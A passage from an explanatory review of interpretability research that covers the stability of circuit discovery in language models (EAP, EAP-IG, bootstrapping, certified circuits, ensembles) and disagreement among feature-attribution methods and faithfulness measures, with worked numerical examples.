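4. For each edge, multiply the difference between the sending component's two outputs by the gradient at the receiving component.

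estimate = (signal on normal prompt − signal on corrupted prompt) × gradient

The researcher then averages each edge's estimates over all the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages, usually ignoring the sign.

EAP assumes that the gradient is constant between an edge's normal and corrupted signals. Suppose M rises with the edge's signal until the signal reaches 1, then levels off. The signal is 4 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing 4 with 0 lowers M by 1, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

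The version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, blends the corrupted prompt into the normal one in small steps and averages the gradient over the steps. Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 4 in four equal steps, and the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the others. The average gradient is 0.25, and multiplying it by the signal's total rise of 4 gives 1, the correct change in the output.

### Bootstrapping and overlap

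Researchers use the bootstrap to see how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts used to find it. From a set of N prompts, they draw N at random with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. They run the whole circuit search on this new set, repeat the process perhaps 100 times, and compare the resulting circuits.

In this invented example, a circuit is limited to three edges. It always includes edges C and D, and the third is either A or B.

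| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Edge B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |

On the original prompts, A wins. A resample might contain prompt 2 twice, prompts 3 and 4 once each, and prompt 1 not at all. A's average is then 1 and B's is 2, so B wins.

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The two circuits here share C and D out of four edges, so their index is 2/4 = 0.5, although each shares two thirds of its edges with the other. To reach 0.8, two circuits of equal size must share about 89% of their edges.

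### How much the circuits change

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) applied these tests to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them tuned to follow instructions. In the first of three standard tasks, the model should complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The second task is subject-verb agreement. In the third, Greater-Than, the model should continue a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43.

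The team first computed exact effects in GPT-2. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the average effect, and for EAP's estimates it often exceeded the average. So an edge's importance varies between prompts, and the approximation adds noise. This alone needn't make circuits unstable, because averaging over 1,000 prompts would reduce even the larger of these errors to about 3% of the average effect. But errors that small can still change whether edges close to the cutoff are included in the circuit.

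They then reran EAP-IG on changed data. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because the team didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. On the other two tasks, the bootstrap averages are 0.43 for overlap and 0.38 for error. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, which is odd because, in theory, two bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size. The datasets probably differed in some other way, such as their size.

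The table suggests that more stable circuits are also more faithful. Within the bootstrap results for the two Llama models, that pattern disappears.

| Task | Overlap, base model | Error, base model | Overlap, instruction-tuned | Error, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Names | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

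The most stable circuits had the highest error. With new datasets instead of bootstrap resamples, the base model's verb-agreement circuits had an overlap of 0.80, but their outputs did not match the model's on 77% of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples, but they stress that the field still has to agree on a principled threshold. Of the eight combinations of model and task they bootstrapped, only verb agreement in GPT-2 passes, with an average overlap of 1.00. That circuit has only one edge under the same default settings, so the perfect overlap is much less impressive.

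### Different circuits with the same error

The search also depends on settings other than the choice of prompts, such as how to combine scores across prompts and what to substitute for an ablated signal. The next table shows seven combinations of these settings for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama. Overlap is measured between each circuit and the median circuit across the seven.

| Scoring method | Scores combined by | Replacement signal | Edges | Overlap with median circuit | Error |
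|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.417 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.086 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Average | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Average at each position | 33 | 0.298 | 0.41 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Gradients at the two end points only | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.419 | 0.20 |

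Six of the seven circuits have almost the same error, although their overlap with the median circuit ranges from 0.086 to 1. Some low overlaps mostly reflect differences in circuit size. For example, the circuit with an overlap of 0.571 has 16 edges, all of which are in the 28-edge median circuit. But the circuit with an overlap of 0.086 shares only three edges with the median circuit.

These circuits may have similar errors because none of them has much effect on the output. Exhaustive searches of tiny networks would suggest a different explanation, that the model has many equally faithful circuits for this task. But the five circuits that use signals from the corrupted prompt have the same error, and a finer measure of the difference between their outputs and the model's also agrees to two digits. On the name task, two settings picked the same six edges, yet their errors were 0.69 and 0.82,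 so the error seems to depend on the replacement signal rather than the choice of edges.

The GPT-2 results support the same conclusion. The single-edge circuit for verb agreement disagreed with the model on only 6% of inputs, but one edge seems unlikely to carry out the task. If circuits this small hardly affect the output, their error mostly measures what the model does when nearly everything has been replaced. Running the same test with an empty circuit would show whether this is the case. Until then, the table is good evidence that settings change the circuit, but weak evidence that the resulting circuits are equally faithful.

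Circuits found under different settings still share some edges. Across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared. Of these, 94 were in at least 30% of the circuits, and a handful were in more than 80%. Average overlap can't show this, because it gives the same weight to an edge that appears in nearly every circuit as to one that appears only once.

### Reducing the noise

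One source of noise is in EAP-IG itself, which gives every step equal weight however far the signal moves. Suppose the signal in the earlier example rises from 0 to 1 in one step and from 1 to 4 in the next. The gradients are 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice the true effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a rule based on conductance:

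score = Σ (gradient in a step × change in the signal during that step)

In the example, this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1. The paper proves that when the output is a sum of separate branches, the new rule always ranks branches with larger effects higher. EAP-IG can rank them in the wrong order.

To test repeatability, the team drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each set. They did this in four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. The circuits found with the new rule overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they did not consistently recover a larger share of the model's behaviour.

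So some of the instability was avoidable noise, but removing it didn't make the circuits measurably more faithful. If changing the scoring rule can make a circuit more stable without making it more faithful, researchers can't assume that the method with the higher stability score found the better explanation.

### Circuits that differ but are interchangeable

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined whether circuits with different edges also do different things. It used ACDC, a method that starts from the whole model and removes an edge whenever replacing it changes the output by less than a set amount. The task was to copy a word from an earlier occurrence of a repeated sequence of random words. The team ran the search three times, on freshly drawn words, in each of five conditions: four word-frequency bands and a mix of frequencies. Across five Pythia models, this produced 75 circuits.

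Circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Circuits from different bands averaged 0.763 and 0.366. Someone who ran the search once per band might have concluded that the model has separate circuits for common and rare words, but two runs on the same band would have differed nearly as much.

Yet the circuits worked about as well on one another's data as on their own. When the team tested a circuit on the words from another run in the same band, its accuracy was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on the words from its own run. Edges labelled as specific to one band also raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers that used different components for two different rules. In those transformers, the circuits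 differed in both their edges and what they did.

How often an edge reappeared was some indication of its importance, but keeping only the edges found in every condition would have discarded too much. In the largest model, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding those that appeared in at least three conditions closed 99% or more of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. Larger models seem to have several routes for the same computation, and each discovery run keeps a different selection of them.

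The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. In this experiment, doing so raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### When the prompts use different mechanisms

Sometimes a circuit changes because the model handles the new prompts differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups.

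A circuit found on one prompt can reverse the model's preference on another. In one pair, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", the prompts' circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones, and that prompt's own circuit gave them 7 points more. The circuit from the first prompt gave the wrong forms 22 points more.

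This seems to conflict with the overlap of about 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts, but they averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges. If each dataset contains a similar mix of sentence types, the averages could stay much the same even though the model uses a different circuit for each type.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created such a mixture on purpose in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They combined equal numbers of addition problems and entity-binding prompts, which ask for the contents of a box described earlier in the text. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour that each circuit recovered when limited to 5% of the model's edges.

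| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, but it consisted almost entirely of edges from the two single-task circuits rather than a new common mechanism. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Bootstrapping would probably not reveal this, because nearly every resample would contain both kinds of prompt in similar numbers and the search could return much the same edges each time. The circuit would be stable and would recover most of the behaviour, but the claim that it is the model's single mechanism for these prompts would be false.

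The same team also compared 136 pairs of variants within a task, such as sentences about two people and sentences about three. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs with transfer both ways, 0.55 for one-way transfer and 0.45 for no transfer. Overlap therefore did not distinguish full transfer from one-way transfer, which together made up 95% of the pairs.

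A better guide to the cause of a disagreement is what happens when researchers add prompts or exchange circuits.

| Cause of the disagreement | If the researcher adds more prompts | If the circuits exchange prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | Reruns agree more | They usually still work |
| Interchangeable routes | Reruns may agree, but other settings can still give another circuit | They still work |
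| Different mechanisms for different prompts | Circuits for different kinds of prompt still differ | They often fail |

Real cases can combine all of these, and Méloux and colleagues accept that instability alone doesn't prove several circuits fit equally well. Testing transfer also requires a sound measure of faithfulness. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, a 31-edge circuit missed a perfect faithfulness score by only 0.27 on one verb-agreement prompt, but a larger circuit missed it by about 80. Such extremes mostly occurred on prompts where the full model barely preferred the right answer. Normalised scores are known to have this weakness.

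Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.6 and −0.3. The circuit is off by 0.4 both times, which is 10% of the model's preference on the first prompt and 400% on the second, for an average error of 205%. If we add up the preferences before dividing, the circuit recovers 3.3 out of 4.1, or about 80%. The paper recommends adding first, because with averaged percentages, a few prompts on which the model has almost no preference could determine whether stability appears to predict faithfulness.

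### Does keeping the stable edges help?

Researchers can use stability to choose a circuit's edges instead of using it to judge the finished circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, for a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. An edge's score is positive if the edge helps the model with the task and negative if it hurts. In GPT-2 on the name task, 9.1% of edges with a non-negligible average score changed sign at least once across ten samples of the data.

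The team bootstrapped the scores ten times and kept an edge only if the 95% confidence interval for its average score excluded zero. The spread of the bootstrap averages already estimates the error in the average, but the team also divided it by √10. This made the interval about three times too narrow, so the filter was more lenient than a true 95% interval would be.

The benchmark tests circuits of different sizes and measures how much of the model's behaviour each one recovers. Its performance score is the area under the curve of recovery against circuit size, so a circuit that does better than the full model gets extra credit. Its distance score measures how far the curve is from exactly 100%, so lower is better. The table shows the effect of the bootstrap filter alone on the validation data.

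| Model and task | Performance, no filter | Performance, filter | Distance, no filter | Distance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, names | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

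The filter improved performance in all six cases, by 1 to 16%. But in four of them it increased the distance between the circuit and the full model, which is the relevant score for faithfulness. For Qwen-2.5 on the name task, the distance grew elevenfold. This may be because an edge whose sign changes can be a real part of the model that helps with some kinds of prompt and hurts with others. When Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with a different way of assembling circuits, performance on the test data improved in four of the six cases.

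Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned the idea into a mathematical guarantee. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs an ordinary circuit search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component gets in if the runs show with high confidence that its true selection rate is above a threshold τ, such as 95%. It is certified as outside the circuit if its exclusion rate is that high, and the method abstains on everything in between. With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions would then be the same for any dataset that differs by at most r additions, deletions or substitutions, where

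r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The main image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image out of 50. For the language tasks, r ranged from 8 to 59, but the largest values required deleting 99% of the 100 prompts, leaving an average of one per run.

The method greatly improved accuracy. The team used photographs from the ImageNet collection to find a circuit in ResNet-101, an image classifier, for each of 100 image categories. They then tested the circuits on ImageNet and on four unfamiliar kinds of image.

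| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Unusual settings, poses and weather | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Blurred images | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Objects from outside the model's categories | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the certified circuits capture the concept and leave out accidental cues. But these scores are a poor measure of faithfulness. On the photographs that fool classifiers, the full model is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits are right 94% of the time, so the circuits behave differently from the model.

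The accuracy may not measure how well a circuit detects its concept either. Each circuit is tested only on images filed under its own category, so a "crocodile" circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. The last row of the table suggests that something like this happens. The objects in that row belong to none of the model's categories, yet the circuits put 98% of them in the category that the test counted as correct. Testing the crocodile circuit on pictures of other animals would show whether it distinguishes crocodiles or favours that answer for any image. In a vision transformer, a different type of image model, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two points.

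The results for GPT-2 are more convincing, because the full model and both kinds of circuit got every familiar prompt right. The certified circuits had 58% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits on the name task and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. Many of the edges that appeared in some runs but not others were evidently unnecessary for the right answer. The guarantee covers only changes to the data, though, not changes of settings like those that left two Llama circuits with only three edges in common.

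## Agreement and disagreement between explanation methods

Researchers can also apply several methods to one prediction and see whether the explanations agree. This requires no retraining, and agreement can seem like a sign that an explanation is right. Most of the evidence concerns attributions to inputs, such as words, pixels or columns in a table.

### Four methods and the questions they answer

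Let f be the model, x the input to explain and b a baseline input, such as a black image or an average customer. The gradient method scores input j by how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly:

gradientⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ

Integrated gradients averages this rate along the straight line from b to x and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ between b and x

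LIME runs the model on many altered copies of x, fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to x, and uses that linear model's coefficients as scores. SHAP methods estimate Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the change in the output when that input is switched from its baseline value to its real one, averaged over every possible order of switching the inputs one at a time.

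Suppose a toy credit model computes

score = min(savings, 5) + years in current job

with savings in thousands of dollars. An applicant has savings of 8 and has been in the job for 2 years.

| Method | Savings | Years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 5 | 2 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 5 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (6, 1) | 0 | 1 |

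The gradient for savings is 0 because savings above 5 earn nothing more. As savings rise from 0 to 8, the gradient is 1 up to 5 and 0 after that, so integrated gradients gives 5/8 × 8 = 5. Both rankings are correct. Years in the job matter more for raising the applicant's score, while savings explain most of the difference from an applicant with nothing. Changing the baseline also reverses the ranking. LIME could produce either ranking, depending on whether its altered copies of x change the inputs slightly or set whole inputs to zero.

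Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that such differences in what methods measure cause most disagreement, more than differences in quality do. They trained a network on artificial data with the outcome X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, where X₂ averages 2. The gradient gave X₂ a score of about 1 in every case. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave scores averaging about 2, while integrated gradients from the average input gave scores centred near 0.

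In tests on real data, most methods other than plain gradients agreed well about which people a given feature mattered more for, but disagreed about which feature mattered most for a given person. This can happen in a linear model because moving the baseline adds the same constant to a feature's score for everyone. Comparisons between people stay the same, but each person's top feature can change.

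### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw scores, which they considered incomparable.

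Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the k highest-scoring features. Suppose k is 3 and two methods give these results:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Debt (−) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Income (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Age (−) |

Feature agreement, the share of features on both lists, is 3/3. Sign agreement also requires the same sign, so it is 2/3. Rank agreement requires the same position rather than the same sign, and only age qualifies, so it is 1/3. Signed rank agreement requires both the same sign and the same position, and is 0. The two remaining measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, apply to any set of features the user chooses.

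The team compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The four datasets covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

On a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, partly because the data had only seven features and k was 5. Any two lists therefore had to share at least three features, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average.

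On the defendant data, methods that measure the same thing agreed strongly. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and both measure sensitivity to small changes. The gradient multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients, and both measure contribution relative to a baseline. Pairs with one method from each group disagreed strongly. The credit example has the same division between the two groups.

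Disagreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units affects agreement, but the two comparisons also involve different methods.

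In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. They often chose a method because of its theory, because it was published recently, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, is based on these 14 people.

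### Why agreement is weak evidence

Some researchers have used agreement as a test of faithfulness. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that a model's attention weights don't explain its predictions, partly because the weights correlated poorly with attribution scores. Others then presented higher correlations as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked whether established attribution methods would pass the same test. They used five datasets and two kinds of model: DistilBERT, a small transformer, and a BiLSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

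τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The table shows the range of average values across the datasets. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
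| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |

On DistilBERT, the two versions of SHAP barely agreed with each other, though each agreed moderately with the method it builds on. Methods agreed more when they shared computation than when they shared a goal. If integrated gradients is wrong about a prediction, Grad-SHAP will probably be wrong in a similar way, so their agreement provides little more evidence than the result of one method.

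Low agreement doesn't prove much either. Neely and colleagues show a film review on which nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including pairs in which neither word matters. Suppose two methods agree perfectly on the two important words in a 20-word sentence and rank the other 18 at random. Pairs among those 18 words make up 153 of the 190 pairs, so τ would average 37/190, or about 0.19.

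Neely and colleagues also doubt that there is a single ideal ranking that every method should find, and they recommend against using agreement to evaluate attention. They suggest instead that people check whether explanations match human intuition for the use at hand. This tests plausibility, so a perfectly faithful explanation could fail if the model relies on something unexpected.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. They consider methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline:

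Σ scoreⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The methods must also be linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

Complete methods can agree exactly on an input's score without showing which way the output will move if that input changes. Suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline, where the input is 0, and 5 at the input we want to explain, which is 10. The output might rise steadily from 0 to 5 and keep rising, or it might reach 6 when the input is 9 and then fall, passing through 5 at 10. A small increase in the input would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second, but every complete method must give the input a score of 5 in both.

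Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem is general for model classes as flexible as neural networks. No rule that uses only such scores can do better than random guessing at deciding whether the output rises or falls with an input, or whether the output is sensitive to that input at all. This is a worst-case result, since the rule has to work for every model in the class, so it doesn't mean attributions are usually misleading. But the paper also reports failures on average, in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

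People draw these conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measure of patient survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs, which would test the explanation directly instead of relying on a signal.

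Someone can also train a model so that different methods agree on a false explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes earlier work in which Slack and colleagues trained models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that LIME and KernelSHAP create. Both methods then produced explanations that showed no discrimination. Because both rely on unrealistic inputs, comparing them would not expose the deception.

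### When disagreement is informative

In their July 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey propose that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four choices: what it means for an input to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, and the set of altered inputs. Otherwise, they say, the disagreement reflects those choices and not the model.

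They suggest checking for trivial causes of disagreement in order. The first check is whether both methods explain the same output number, using the same units, such as words or pixels. The second is whether the methods use the same baseline and the same notion of absence. The third is how much each method's answer changes with a larger computing budget. A researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if these checks find no trivial cause. Most of the pairs that Krishna and colleagues compared would fail an early check, because a gradient has no baseline.

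The rule helps prevent overinterpretation but is probably too strict. In a linear model, integrated gradients, Shapley values and the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline all give the same scores when they use the same baseline. If the scores differ, the model can't be linear between the baseline and the input. For savings in the credit model, the gradient times the distance is 0 × 8 = 0, while integrated gradients gives 5. This difference shows that the benefit of savings levels off, even though the methods don't share a path. Such disagreement is evidence about the model's shape, but it doesn't show that either explanation is wrong.

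### Averaging several methods

The best argument for using several methods is that their errors may cancel. If each method estimates the same true effect, this identity holds exactly:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Suppose the true effect is 4.

| Estimates | Spread | Average squared error | Average estimate | Its squared error |
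|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 8 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 0.67 | 9.67 | 7 | 9.00 |

The error of the average can't exceed the methods' average error, though the average may be no better than the best method. Any gain comes entirely from disagreement between the methods. The estimates 6, 7 and 8 agree much more closely than the others, but they share an error in one direction, which averaging can't remove. Averaging also only makes sense if the methods estimate the same thing, so averaging a gradient with a Shapley value doesn't give an estimate of either.

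Circuit discovery is a reasonable place to try this because several versions of edge attribution patching (EAP) approximate the same quantity, the effect of ablating an edge. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) entered combinations of methods in the competition for which Nikankin and colleagues built their bootstrap filter. One entry averaged the scores from three versions of EAP. Another started edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges the model can do without, from EAP-IG's scores. A third averaged all four sets of scores.

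The table shows the competition's two scores on the private test data. Higher is better for performance, and lower is better for distance from the full model.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average performance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP versions | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
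| EAP-IG, then edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging all four raised performance by 15%. Averaging only the three related versions brought no overall gain, because a large drop on the multiple-choice task cancelled the improvements on names. These results fit the identity, since closely related methods are likely to share errors. But the average of all four includes edge pruning, which did well by itself, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from diversity.

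The distance score matters more for faithfulness, and on that score the best combination only matched EAP-IG. It did slightly better on the public test data, 0.03 against 0.04, but Mondorf and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because they could not reproduce the baselines precisely. So the ensemble found circuits that perform the tasks better, but there is little evidence that these circuits resemble the model more closely.

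The team also tried taking each edge's lowest score across the methods, which roughly amounts to keeping only the edges that every method selects. Taking the average worked better, although the paper gives no figures for the comparison.

### Agreement on a single prediction

Krishna et al. and Neely et al. measured agreement between explanation methods but did not measure faithfulness, and Mondorf et al. scored circuits for whole tasks, not for single predictions. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether agreement on one prediction makes its explanation more likely to be faithful, which a user with one prediction to explain would want to know.

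Agreement between explanation methods might indicate that a prediction is easy to explain. When a model is nearly linear between the baseline and the input, methods that measure contributions from that baseline will agree, and their scores will predict the effects of ablation well. When inputs interact strongly, the methods can differ more, and any single list of scores summarizes the prediction less well.

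To test this, researchers could score how well methods with the same baseline but different computations agree on each of several thousand predictions. They would then use ablation to measure how faithful each explanation is. The comparison would need to control for the number of inputs and the model's confidence, because short texts may produce both higher agreement and better faithfulness scores. Using only complete methods would be a bad choice, since completeness forces some of their agreement.

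### Training a model so that its explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, made agreement a training goal. Their loss combines the usual error on the task with a penalty when the gradient and integrated gradients disagree:

loss = (1 − λ) × task error + λ × disagreement

They trained small networks on three tabular datasets covering bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity. On unseen housing data, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and integrated gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training had not targeted, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy on the electricity data fell by less than two percentage points, and all the networks stayed more accurate than a linear model.

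The higher agreement comes from changing the model, so it can't show that explanations of the original model were right. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path, so Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the easiest way to match it to the gradient at the end of the path may be to make the gradient constant throughout. That would make the model more nearly linear. Explanations of the new model might then be more accurate, but that would need testing.

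Two methods can also agree because neither tests the model where the explanation fails. Suppose a model's output is x₁ + x₂ everywhere near the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but a backup mechanism keeps the output at 2 if x₁ is missing, at (0, 1). At (1, 1), both the gradient and integrated gradients give each input a score of 1. These scores suggest that removing x₁ would lower the output from 2 to 1, but the output would stay at 2. The training penalty would be zero here because the methods agree, so it would not change the model.

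A signal becomes weaker evidence once training rewards it, because the model can then improve the signal without becoming easier to explain correctly. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus makes the choice of explainer matter less to the people who rely on the result, but doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

A researcher testing whether agreement, or any other signal, predicts faithfulness has to choose a measure of faithfulness, and the measures can conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common ones:

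- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs when somebody alters the input. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop in output when the model keeps only the top-scoring inputs. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the model loses the top-scoring inputs. Higher is better.

Their proof uses a constructed model with four inputs that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using the top two inputs from each.

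| Scores for the four inputs | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation ranks first on each measure. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 perfectly predict the effect of removing any single input, yet inputs 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, while inputs 2 and 3 alone produce 7. Removing inputs 3 and 4 lowers the output the most, to 1. The measures disagree even though adding an input never lowers the model's output, because the inputs work in combination and the effect of removing two together isn't the sum of their separate effects.

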